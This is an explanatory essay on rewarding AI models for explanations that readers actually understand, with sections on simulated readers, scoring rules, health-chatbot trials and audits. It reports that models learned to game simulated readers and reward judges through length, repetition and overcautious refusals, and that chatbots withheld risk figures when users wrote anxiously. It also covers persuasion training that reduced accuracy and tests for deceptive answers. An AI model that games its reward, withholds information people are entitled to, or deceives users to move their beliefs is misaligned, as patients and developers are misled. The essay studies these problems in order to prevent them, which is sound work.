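A well-calibrated model can still explain a risk badly. Suppose it is 99% sure that the chance of infection is 8 in 100. The reply "Positive predictive value 0.08, confidence 0.99" would earn almost the maximum reward under Damani and colleagues' formula, because the reward doesn't depend on the wording. A patient who has just tested positive could easily mistake the 99% for the chance of being infected.

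## Rewarding what readers understand

Damani and colleagues applied their scoring rule to the confidence a model reported in its own answer. Under such a rule, a reply such as "Positive predictive value 0.08, confidence 0.99" can earn full marks even if the patient doesn't understand it. A developer can apply the same kind of rule to the reader's belief instead. The model writes an explanation, and someone reads it and states how likely the infection is, or chooses an action such as taking the second test. The developer scores that response against the truth and updates the model to make explanations like the successful ones more likely. Training needs many thousands of responses, so developers usually replace people with a simulated reader, a model that predicts what people would believe or do after reading a text, until the final test.

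Rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it no incentive to explain them well. When Wen and colleagues trained a model this way on their reading task, its explanations were generally so unconvincing that the people checking them chose "unsure". The task's shortened stories may have contributed to this.

The closest studies of this loop used trivia questions, social-media posts and science news, not explanations of risk.

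### Scoring a reader's forecast

The idea goes back to *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), which defines a model as linguistically calibrated if readers can make calibrated forecasts from its text. For example, about 70% of the answers that readers consider 70% likely should be right. The definition depends on the reader as well as the text, so a model could meet it for doctors but not for patients.

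One of their trivia questions asks for the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's barrel of apples. The model received a request for a paragraph on the subject. A reader then saw the paragraph and the question, and divided 100% among the possible answers. The reward was

reward = log f(y)

where f(y) is the probability the reader gave to the correct answer, y. If the paragraph leads the reader to give *Treasure Island* 75%, the reward is −0.29. If it leads the reader to give that book only 5%, the reward is −3.0. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule.

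The researchers used a small model, Llama 2 7B, and first had to teach it to express doubt. They sampled eight paragraphs on each topic and had a larger model, Claude 2, merge them into one, with a confidence for each claim based on how many of the eight contained it. They trained Llama to imitate these summaries. They then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader, which took little compute to run and had been trained on Claude's forecasts. One part of this reader listed the answers that a paragraph suggested, and the other gave each answer a probability. A penalty for drifting far from its starting point limited how much Llama could exploit the reader's mistakes. Finally, the researchers took the five versions of Llama with the highest rewards and kept the one whose paragraphs led Claude itself to the best-calibrated forecasts.

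In a later test with people, the average gap between readers' confidence and how often they were right was 0.116, compared with 0.404 for a model trained only to be factually correct. Readers' accuracy was almost the same, at 60.1% and 59.6%. Imitating the summaries had already reduced the gap to 0.163, so most of the improvement came before the reward included the reader's forecasts.

The human readers had an easier task than a patient has. Band and colleagues selected 15 of 117 crowdworkers through two rounds of tests and later dropped five whose answers had become unreliable. They told the readers to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew, whereas a patient reading a leaflet starts with a belief and may not give it up. Many of the model's statements were also percentages, so a reader often only had to copy a number.

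Good calibration is also not enough. If the clinic told all 1,000 people that they have a 1% chance of infection, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 10 of them are infected, but it would be ignoring their test results. A proper scoring rule gives a better average score to forecasts that use the results, which is a reason to train on the rule rather than on the calibration gap.

### Training on people's decisions

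Band's simulated reader learned from another language model, but the one in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) learned from people's decisions about whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post. That task involves no risk calculation, so the study supports the training method but doesn't directly show which risk explanations work.

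The researchers collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-5.4 write a version of each. Three leading models then wrote hints to help readers judge whether each post was AI-written, such as "Look for em dashes." The hints never stated a verdict, because people tend to accept a verdict without checking it. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers on a public website made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 of the posts, each shown with a set of hints. They were right 51.3% of the time overall, hardly better than chance, and 41.2% of the time on AI-written posts.

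Next, Shu and colleagues trained a simulator to predict the share of people who would answer "AI" for a given post and set of hints. It used five small networks that took their input from Qwen 3.6, a larger model they left unchanged. On posts held out of training, it predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly. Always choosing the majority answer for each post and set of hints would have predicted 72.9% in the collected data. A version given only the posts predicted 60.8%, so the hints affected what people decided. Since people were barely more accurate than chance, many of the original hints must have misled them.

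Qwen 3.6 then learned to write better hints. It wrote eight sets for each post, and each set earned

reward = max(1 + log q, −5)

where q is the simulator's predicted probability that a person would answer correctly. A set with q = 0.9 earns 0.89, and one with q = 0.1 earns −1.30, so the model loses much more from a misleading set than it gains from a good one. The floor of −5 limits the damage from an extreme prediction that may be the simulator's error. As in Band's study, a penalty kept the model near its starting point, and a small charge for length encouraged short hints.

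In the final experiment, 693 new participants made 7,455 decisions about 678 new posts. Each person saw hints from one of four versions of Qwen 3.6, which differed in their training reward. The accuracy figures are estimates that allow for differences between people and between posts:

| What the training rewarded | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions predicted from human data | 63.7% |
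| Correct decisions predicted from a language model's imitation of people | 55.1% |
| The model's own correct verdicts | 54.6% |
| Hints that an AI judge preferred | 51.0% |

The version trained on its own verdicts identified 85.7% of test posts correctly, but people given its hints identified only 54.6%. Evidently, a model can be good at a task and bad at helping people with it. The AI judge failed because, even for AI-written posts, 83.6% of the hints it preferred described signs of a human writer, such as informal language.

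The second row matters most for anyone hoping to avoid collecting human data. Shu and colleagues asked Qwen 3.6 to play a participant and generated another 21,263 decisions. With the same hints, Qwen was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people. A simulator trained on Qwen's decisions predicted them very well, but those decisions were a poor substitute for people's. Qwen could recognise AI writing without useful hints, so its answers revealed little about which hints people need.

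The 63.7% calls for caution for two reasons. The groups ranged from 119 to 230 people, a spread that equal random assignment would almost never produce. If people dropped out of some groups at higher rates than others, those who stayed may not be comparable. The hints may also have worked by revealing the model's verdict. Hints about "balanced" or "polished" phrasing suggest that an AI wrote the text, and rewarding a model for correct decisions encourages it to use such words whenever it judges the text likely to be AI-written. People would then make better decisions without getting better at recognising AI writing themselves. In a risk explanation, the equivalent would be a reassuring tone that leads readers to guess a low number.

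### Readers who forget

People answer from memory and sometimes admit that they don't know. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, built both habits into a simulated reader of science news. Their measure compares the share of questions a person answers correctly before and after reading an article:

gain = after − before

normalised gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The second version divides the gain by the room for improvement, so someone who rises from 80% to 90% has the same normalised gain as someone who rises from 40% to 70%. Each article had six multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, all with the option "I do not know", which separates people who lack a belief from people who hold a false one.

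The researchers first tested 30 science and engineering students on 30 topics. Scores started at about 20% and rose to 80% after a news article, 75% after the research paper's own abstract and 49% after a social-media post. They then tried to reproduce the students' answers with a language model. Simply asking it to answer made it far too accurate, and they added one restriction after another:

| | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" |
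|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model with a plain prompt | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| With five types of reader to imitate | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| With limited memory as well | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| With the "I do not know" option as well | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| With answers drawn from stated probabilities as well | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Telling the model to act like a student who skims or guesses made almost no difference, because it could still work out the answers from the text or from clues in the questions. Limiting its memory helped more. The model had to write a short note of what a reader would remember, then answer from the note without the article. It gave a probability for each option, including "I do not know", and a program drew one answer at random according to those probabilities, so the answer was not always the option the model considered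 best.

If a language model stands in for the lay reader when risk explanations are scored, the reward will be misleading if that model is much better at probability than laypeople. Suppose an answer gives a patient the base rate of a disease (1%), the test's sensitivity (80%) and its false-positive rate (9.6%), but not the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. A current language model would immediately calculate that chance as 7.8%, so the answer would get the full reward. Very few people can do the same, though more succeed when the figures are given as natural frequencies. Because the simulated reader can do the calculation from either format, the reward would not train the model to use the one that people understand better.

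Soós and colleagues used their simulated reader to filter training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. They kept articles with a positive simulated gain and trained a small model to imitate them. In a second human study, people read articles from this model and from a more elaborate system that used the same small model without the extra training. They answered 88.1% of questions correctly after reading the trained model's articles and 85.5% after the other system's. The normalised gain was 0.777 versus 0.719, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The plain gain was 45.7 points versus 44.6, a difference that could easily be chance.

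The study doesn't show that the filter caused the improvement, since the other system had not been trained on any such articles. The study compared filtered with unfiltered training only on the simulated reader. The simulated reader's overall mix of right, wrong and "I do not know" answers was close to the students', but it predicted poorly which topics people would learn most about. A reward has to be higher for a better explanation than for a worse one on the same question, so matching the overall mix is not enough.

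A patient who believes the 80% also differs from one who has no idea. In *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners*, Woo, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated student separate scores for correct knowledge and for particular misconceptions. A text could improve a student's knowledge without removing a misconception, and a misconception that remained made the matching wrong answer more likely. Separate scores suit the screening question because a patient can read "8 in 100", remember it for a minute and return to the leaflet's 80%. But Woo and colleagues chose the strength of these effects themselves and had not yet checked them against real people.

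### Scoring the screening answer

In the clinic, 8 of the 103 people with a positive result have the infection. Suppose an explanation leaves a reader believing that the chance is 80%. The Brier score of that belief is 0.2² = 0.04 for each of the 8 infected people and 0.8² = 0.64 for each of the other 95. The average is

(8 × 0.04 + 95 × 0.64) / 103 ≈ 0.59

A reader who ends up believing the chance is 8% has an average score of about 0.07, where lower is better. A perfect explanation can't reduce this further, because nobody can tell from one test which 8 people are infected. The developer knows the event tree, so a program can calculate these averages directly. If it scored each belief against a single imaginary patient, a good explanation would sometimes score badly by chance.

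As the previous section explained, the Brier score barely penalizes a reader who repeats the 1% base rate. The logarithmic score that Band and colleagues used suits small risks better. Its penalty for a belief of 80% is 13 times its penalty for 1%, compared with more than 100 times for the Brier score. But an answer of "0%" produces an infinite penalty, so Band and colleagues raised any probability below 1 in 10,000 to that value.

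A reward for the total alone would also accept the patient described earlier who believes the 8% because they think the test is wrong 92% of the time. Further questions expose the mistake. The penalty here is the amount that each answer adds to the expected Brier score:

| Question | Correct answer | This patient's answer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is infection after a positive result? | 8% | 8% | 0.00 |
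| How likely is it after a negative result? | 0.2% | 92% | 0.84 |
| What share of infections does the test detect? | 80% | 8% | 0.52 |
| How likely is infection after a positive result if your partner has it? | 48% | 8% | 0.16 |
| How likely is it after two positive results? | 41% | 8% | 0.11 |

The average penalty over the five questions is 0.33, so an explanation that produces this belief would no longer pass for a good one.

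With compound risks, errors in separate branches can cancel out. In the cold house with a storm-prone generator, the power fails in 1 winter out of 10 and the generator fails in 1 of every 4 power cuts, so both fail in 1 winter out of 40. A reader who swaps the two figures also gets 1 in 40, but expects power cuts two and a half times as often as they happen and trusts the generator far too much. The reward therefore needs a question about each branch that could change a decision, but not about every intermediate count.

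If the five questions never change, the model may learn to list their answers, so the developer should vary the questions and keep some out of training. Questions with a changed fact, such as the infected partner, are especially useful because a reader can't answer them by repeating a sentence. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses a similar test for models that describe their own behaviour. It scores a description by how well an outside reader can use it to predict how the model will respond to related requests.

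### Explanations that only work on the simulator

A model in training gets far more feedback from a simulated reader than from real ones, and it learns whatever raises the simulated reader's score. The simulated students built by Woo and colleagues could be easy to exploit in this way. Their program rates short passages as clearer and detects corrected misconceptions partly from phrases such as "rather than" and "instead of". A model rewarded by these students could raise its score by filling its answers with short sentences containing those phrases, whether or not they corrected anything. This did not happen in the study, because Woo and colleagues used the students only to compare readings.

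*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives examples of models that exploited another automatic judge, a learned reward, by giving overly cautious or very long answers. A chatbot that withholds a risk figure could be overly cautious in the same way.

One example in this 2025 paper is a stock refusal to give advice about self-harm. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a small model used as a judge gave higher scores to long replies, repetition and needless reaffirmation of what the other speaker had said, and the model being trained learned to produce them. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that the researchers had not used in training.

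A second reader outside the training loop is therefore a useful safeguard that takes little effort to add. If the reward keeps rising while the second reader's answers stop improving, the model is probably exploiting the first reader. Band and colleagues used such a check when they chose their final version. The check can still fail if the two readers share a weakness, as two language models that can both apply Bayes' rule would.

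A stronger defence is to pause training from time to time, show people the latest explanations and retrain the simulator on their answers. The simulator first learns from explanations that existed before training, so its predictions become less reliable as the model's writing changes. Between these rounds, a developer can compare the predictions of several simulators trained separately. Shu and colleagues averaged the predictions of their five networks, but a developer could also lower the reward when the networks disagree, since disagreement suggests that an explanation is unlike any that people have judged.

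A listener can also be used to improve the model's own answers. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trained a model to predict which of two images people would prefer. Part of the reward depended on whether a second, unchanging model favoured the correct image when given the first model's reasoning. This made the first model more accurate, but the listener wasn't meant to resemble a layperson, so the result doesn't support using such a listener for patients.

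### Scaring or soothing people into the right number

Rewarding a model for changing people's beliefs without checking its claims is dangerous. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models trying to persuade them. In one method, a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations predicted how far each of at least 12 candidate replies would shift the person's opinion, and the chatbot sent the one with the largest predicted shift. For two open models, this increased the average shift by 2.3 percentage points. Across the experiments, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

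Hackenburg's reward had no correct answer, whereas a scoring rule for risk rewards only beliefs close to the truth. That removes the incentive to push people as far as possible, but not the incentive to use unfair means. A patient who puts their risk at 80% might lower it to 8% after reading "These tests are nearly always wrong, so try not to think about it." Someone who guesses that their thirty-year flood risk is 1% might raise it to 26% after a frightening story about a drowned family. Both would have the right number without being able to say what would change it.

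The simplest protection is the earlier specification's rule that an inaccurate answer fails, regardless of what readers believe after reading it. This rules out the sentence claiming that tests are nearly always wrong, but it doesn't rule out the flood story, which may be true.

Scoring the same explanation with readers who start from different beliefs should catch more of these cases. A good explanation brings one patient down from 80% to about 8% and another up from 1% to about 8%. Soothing language lowers both beliefs and a frightening story raises both, so either one moves one patient closer to 8% and the other further away. To learn how starting beliefs affect a reader's response, the simulator would have to be trained on people whose beliefs the developer had recorded before they read the explanation. Shu's data would not be enough, because the volunteers gave only their decisions after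 reading.

### Readers whom an average hides

As an invented example, suppose 80 of every 100 users are comfortable with numbers and 20 are not. One explanation succeeds with 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 76% overall. Another succeeds with 80% and 55%, or 75% overall. A reward based on the average would choose the first explanation, even though it leaves 16 of the 20 less confident users with the wrong idea, compared with 9 for the second.

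The developer can instead reward the success rate of the group that does worst, which is 20% for the first explanation and 55% for the second. This reward is noisy when groups are small, so each group needs enough readers. It can also make explanations slower for people who need less help. A chatbot can avoid much of this problem by learning something about the user and choosing between the two explanations.

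Neither approach works if the simulator can't distinguish between readers. Shu and colleagues collected no demographic information, and their simulator predicts only how people as a whole will divide. The five types of reader in the KnowledgeGain study are a better model. Soós and colleagues based them on how 30 science and engineering students answered, and they include people who often say "I do not know" and people who become overconfident after reading. A developer could calculate a separate reward for each type, but types based on these students don't cover the general public.

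Adapting the text doesn't always help either. Woo and colleagues gave simulated students more explanation and more direct correction when their quiz answers were weak. In computer science, accuracy rose from 83.4% with fixed readings to 86.5% with adapted ones. The gain in chemistry was too small to be sure of, and there was none in biology.

Averaging squared errors causes another problem, even when all readers are alike. If nine readers in ten end up at the correct figure of 8% and the tenth stays at 80%, the average penalty is 0.05. A vague explanation that leaves everyone at 25% gets a penalty of only 0.03. The score from the earlier specification, the share of readers whose beliefs fall within an acceptable range, would give the first explanation 90% and the second 0%. But it gives no credit for moving a reader from 80% to 20%, so a model that starts badly would have little to learn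 from. A sensible compromise is to train with the scoring rule and use the share within range to decide which version of the model to keep.

### Beliefs or actions

Shu and colleagues could reward actions because each post had one correct label, but most decisions about risk have no such label. Suppose the clinic offers immediate treatment to everyone with a positive result. Treating all 103 people would help 8 of them and expose the other 95 to side effects without benefit. Immediate treatment is worthwhile for someone who considers a delay in treating a real infection more than about 12 times as bad as needless treatment (95 / 8 ≈ 12). Someone who dreads the side effects could reasonably wait for the second test. If the developer rewarded the choice of treatment, the model would learn to talk that person out of their priorities.

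We can also infer little about people's beliefs from their actions. A patient who thinks they have an 80% chance of being ill will probably take the second test, and so will one who thinks the chance is 8%. If the model is rewarded when patients take the test, it gets the same reward for an explanation that leads to either belief, although the first patient may spend the weeks before the test convinced that they are ill.

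Rewarding beliefs avoids both problems. Band and colleagues rely on a proof that someone with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate how well each option will turn out for them on average, by their own standards. Two patients who both believe the risk is 8% can then choose differently, one getting treatment and the other waiting, and the developer doesn't have to decide who is right.

Beliefs are harder to collect than choices, because stating a probability takes more effort than clicking one of two buttons, and some people find it difficult. If the developer does need to reward a choice, readers should say how they compare the two harms before they read the explanation. Otherwise, the model could earn the reward by changing what they care about. The reward can then depend on whether their choice fits their stated comparison and the true probability of 8%.

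## Testing with people and auditing a deployed system

Simulated readers can guide training, but only tests with real people can show whether the finished chatbot leaves patients with the right belief about their risk. A developer can run a randomised trial to test this before release. After release, users ask questions that nobody planned for and the developer keeps updating the model, so someone also has to check the answers users receive.

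### The model alone and the model with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) shows why testing the model alone isn't enough. In this trial, researchers gave everyday medical scenarios to 1,298 British adults. Each person chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally used at home, which was mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

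| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and did about as well at choosing an action.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of what the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but many users did not include it in their answer. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in users' final answers, so users were not very good at picking out the correct ones.

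Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with simulated patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulated patients did poorly on different scenarios than people did, so a developer could not have used the simulation to learn where to look for problems.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The task was to identify an illness, whereas a patient with a test result needs a probability. But a risk explanation can fail in the same two ways, because the patient may not mention that their partner is infected, and may read "8 in 100" and still believe the leaflet's 80%.

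### A trial of risk explanations

A trial could use the clinic's screening programme. All participants imagine that they have tested positive, read the leaflet, and are randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group gets nothing more, another reads a good explanation by a human writer, and people in the third ask the chatbot questions in their own words. The comparison with the human-written explanation is more important, because if the chatbot beats only the leaflet, the clinic could perhaps do just as well by printing a better leaflet. A fourth group could use the chatbot as it was before training, to show what the training contributed.

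Afterwards, everyone estimates the chance of infection and answers the earlier questions about negative results, the test's sensitivity, an infected partner and a second positive test. The trial should also cover a risk that builds up over time, such as the chance of a flood over thirty years, because success in explaining one test result is weak evidence of success with other compound risks.

Participants should also decide whether to start treatment immediately. The best choice depends on their values, so the trial has to supply those. Half the participants could read that delaying treatment of a real infection is 5 times as bad as needless treatment, and the other half that it is 20 times as bad. The best choice then depends only on the chance of infection:

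| Believed chance of infection | If delay is 5 times as bad | If delay is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Wait | Wait |
| 8% | Wait | Treat |
| 80% | Treat | Treat |

A group will mostly wait in the first version and mostly choose treatment in the second only if its members believe the figure is near 8%. With only one version, a chatbot could score well by making everyone cautious.

The participants should answer the same questions again two weeks later, without the leaflet or the conversation. Real patients may wait that long for a second test, and what they remember affects whether they turn up and how much they worry while they wait.

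Separate results for people with weaker and stronger number skills require a larger trial. Suppose 60% of readers reach the right belief with the human-written text and the developer hopes for 75% with the chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about 150 people in each group, 300 in total. Testing for the difference separately at two skill levels requires about 600 people. Showing that the chatbot's benefit is 15 percentage points larger at one level than at the other requires about 1,200. If a quarter of participants don't come back after two weeks, the developer has to recruit a third more people to have enough delayed answers.

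*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between measuring outcomes that are easier to trace to the model and measuring those, such as death rates, that matter more to patients but have many other causes. Readers' beliefs are easier to trace to the model, so they suit this trial as the main outcome. A later study in a real clinic could record how many patients return for the second test.

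### Feeling informed and being informed

Many studies ask people whether an answer was clear or helpful, which takes one question and needs no answer key. Rebitschek and colleagues warn that people can feel well informed after reading poor information, which could make a useless intervention seem effective.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of a patient. The physicians found clear differences between the chatbots, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With so few raters, these findings may not generalize, but a developer who relied on the laypeople's ratings would have had no reason to prefer one chatbot to another.

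People can also understand more than they think. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) had 15 people explore a display of a made-up patient's risk of type 2 diabetes. Users could change the patient's age, weight and smoking status and see how the risk changed. For nine of them, the researchers compared self-ratings of understanding with scores the researchers later assigned from interviews. Six understood the main display better than they had thought, and eight understood the adjustable inputs better than they had thought. One person understood far less than they believed.

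The study had no control group, and most participants had a background in science or technology, so it can't show that interactive displays improve understanding. The researchers may also have marked participants more generously than participants rated themselves. The interviews are more useful to someone designing a chatbot. One participant could not tell whether the percentage covered the next ten years or a lifetime. Another, who saw the risk rise as the patient's weight fell, would have trusted the display more if it had behaved as expected. In a trial that measured only trust, that reaction would count against the display even if the figure were right.

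Warnings about chatbots raise the same problem. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual short disclaimer. The other four first read cards that described risks of language models with examples. The cards differed in whether they focused on health and whether they explained how the risks arise. Everyone then looked at the same five prepared health conversations.

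Trust in chatbots for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 among people who saw only the disclaimer and 2.73 among those who read the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health lowered trust more than general cards did. But the cards did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who knew more about AI, those who read the cards were more confident than those who saw only the disclaimer.

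Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, so it is unclear whether anyone became better at spotting a bad answer. Lower trust would help a patient whose chatbot repeats the 80% figure but harm one whose chatbot correctly gives 8%. A trial should therefore record how sure people are of each belief and report how many are sure but wrong, since these people see the least reason to ask a nurse.

### Auditing real questions

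An audit of a live chatbot starts with questions that users asked, including misspelled and incomplete ones, whereas a trial tests a few questions that its designers chose. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests give the model a tidy case and so skip the stage at which a doctor would draw out the patient's main concern. Tidying the wording also changes the answers. When Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) rewrote real patients' messages in neutral medical language for *Green Shielding*, the models gave shorter and more plausible lists of possible diagnoses but left out more of the likely and dangerous ones.

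A simple random sample would waste most of the auditors' time. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), conversations about physical health made up less than 6% of the sample, but a detector flagged 68.8% of their turns as risky. Most of those flags meant that the user might be relying on the chatbot for health or legal matters, not that the answers were wrong. At that rate, fewer than 60 of 1,000 random conversations would be about physical health, and fewer still would involve a compound risk. Auditors should sample more heavily from frequently flagged topics, then weight the results to estimate how often errors occur across the whole service.

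For each sampled question, one person draws the event tree without seeing the chatbot's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence which branches they include. They note the source of each probability and any fact that only the user could supply. A second person then compares the answer with the tree, checking the numbers, groups and time periods. They also list any missing branch that would change the total or the user's decision, and look for misleading framing, such as a relative risk with no absolute one. If the tree has a gap, a confident single figure counts as an error even if it happens to be close.

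### Changing one feature at a time

Real conversations differ in many ways at once, so they can't show why one user got a better answer than another. To find out, the auditor sends pairs of questions that differ in a single feature. Anxious wording made some chatbots withhold numbers, as described earlier, and other features may have similar effects. Some changes should leave the risk alone and others should move it:

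| Change to the screening question | Correct chance of infection |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The user says they are terrified | 8% |
| The infection is more serious | 8% |
| The question is in another language or in simpler words | 8% |
| The user asks to hear that it is probably nothing | 8% |
| The user's partner has the infection | 48% |
| A second, independent test is also positive | 41% |

The last two rows are necessary because a chatbot that always answered "8%" would pass all the others. The auditor should record the wording as well as the number, since the number can stay at 8% while the answer becomes more reassuring.

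Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 6,614 pairs of questions such as "How effective is this treatment?" and "How ineffective is this treatment?" Both questions in a pair came with the same summaries of medical trials, and another model judged the direction of the evidence as described in each answer. Answers to opposite wordings agreed 72.0% of the time, while two answers to the identical question agreed 76.2% of the time. Opposite wording therefore added about 4 percentage points of disagreement to the roughly 24 that occurred with identical wording.

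The effect was larger in four-turn conversations, where the user mentioned friends' experiences and online testimonials, then announced a decision. Agreement was 78.4% between repeats of the same conversation and 70.7% between conversations with opposite framing. Plain language did not make models more sensitive to the framing, although this was tested with only two types of question. All the models were also given the right documents, whereas a live chatbot may find different documents when a user writes in everyday words.

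An average can hide changes in individual answers. Li and colleagues added a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety to exam questions for GPT-4.1-mini. The model's overall accuracy barely changed, but about 13% of its answers switched between right and wrong. An auditor should therefore compare the answers to both versions of each question before averaging.

The rarer the error an auditor wants to catch, the more times each question has to be repeated. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question in 5% of runs, ten runs have a 40% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and twenty runs have a 64% chance. Reaching 95% takes 59 runs. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) ran 45 cases ten times each on 22 ChatGPT models. The best model was right 74% of the time. Newer models were not better overall,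 so a good audit result for one version may not apply to the next.

Long conversations need their own tests. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) extended simulated conversations and compared the scores before and after. An auditor testing risk explanations could ask for the chance of infection early on, discuss something else for several turns, and then misquote the chatbot's answer by writing "so, as you said, it's 80%". The chatbot should correct the figure.

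### When raters disagree

Checking a number against an event tree leaves little room for opinion, but judging whether an answer is misleading leaves plenty. Two raters may also agree partly by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each pass 80 of 100 answers and agree on 80 of the 100 verdicts. If they had passed answers at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each had passed half the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

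In the cancer-screening research mentioned earlier, Rebitschek and colleagues used the same newer marking scheme in two studies, and agreement between raters rose from a kappa of 0.38 in the first to 0.71 in the second. Research assistants scored the answers in the first study, and two researchers scored them in the second. The answers also differed, so experience may not explain the whole improvement, but training raters on practice answers is an obvious first step.

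When raters agree less, an audit needs more answers. If their mistakes are random, comparing two versions of a chatbot takes about 1/κ times as many answers as it would with perfect raters, where κ (kappa) measures agreement. With a kappa of 0.4, a comparison that needed 150 answers per version now needs 375. Averaging two ratings of every answer lowers that to about 260 answers per version, but takes about 520 ratings. Rating more answers once each is therefore a more efficient way to compare averages, but two raters should score every answer when the goal is to find individual answers that could harm someone, with a third rater to settle disagreements.

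The third rater usually sees only the answers on which the first two disagreed, and so misses any mistake that both made. If both confuse sensitivity with the chance of infection, for example, their ratings will agree. The third rater should also check a random sample of the answers on which the first two agreed.

Published evaluations rarely reach this standard. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged chatbots' health answers. Most had five raters or fewer, many used criteria the researchers had written themselves, and only eight checked whether the chatbot gave the same answer when asked again. The limitation the studies reported most often was the raters' subjectivity.

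### Checking an answer fact by fact

One way to make judgments less subjective is to ask about each fact separately. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, built such a system out of language models. It splits the information that a chatbot had into single facts and gives each a weight from 1 for background to 3 for a fact that would change the reader's conclusion. It then scores how the answer treats each fact in four respects: whether it omits the fact, distorts it, shifts attention away from it or obscures it with vague language. Each score is 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1. The final index is

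index = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of fact i and mᵢ is the average of its four scores.

Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 answers to prompts that pressure a model to deceive, for example by playing down a drug's side effects. Two experts had labelled each answer as deceptive or honest, with a kappa of 0.84. With GPT-4o as the scorer, DECOR gave the deceptive answer a higher index than the honest one in 93.5% of possible pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking GPT-4o directly whether an answer was deceptive gave 89.9%. On 47 longer conversations, DECOR's figure fell to 65.4%, although the other methods did worse.

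Nobody appears to have tried DECOR on risk explanations, and its averaging could hide the most important kind of omission. Suppose an answer about the screening test conveys four facts perfectly, with weights of 2, 2, 2 and 1, but omits the fact that only 8 of the 103 people who test positive are infected, which has a weight of 3. The omitted fact scores 1 for omission and 0 on the other three scores, so its average is 0.25 and the answer's index is only 0.075. In Cai's tests, where deception tended to be spread across several of the four scores, averaging them worked better than taking the worst. An auditor of risk explanations should still fail any answer that omits a decisive fact, whatever its index. The auditor also has to supply the facts from the event tree, because users' questions rarely contain them.

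Any such detector is itself a screening test. Suppose 20 of 1,000 live answers are misleading, and the detector flags 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged answers, about 16%, are misleading, so people have to review the flags before anyone reports an error rate.

### Language models as judges

A language model can score thousands of answers in the time a person takes to score a few, and it often agrees with experts about as well as they agree with one another. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of models came within one point of clinicians' scores 79% to 93% of the time. This is a lenient standard, since two people scoring at random on a five-point scale would meet it 52% of the time. The panel was also stricter than the clinicians, by almost a full point on clinical safety. Strict scores may help find dangerous answers, but they would give a poor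 estimate of how common such answers are.

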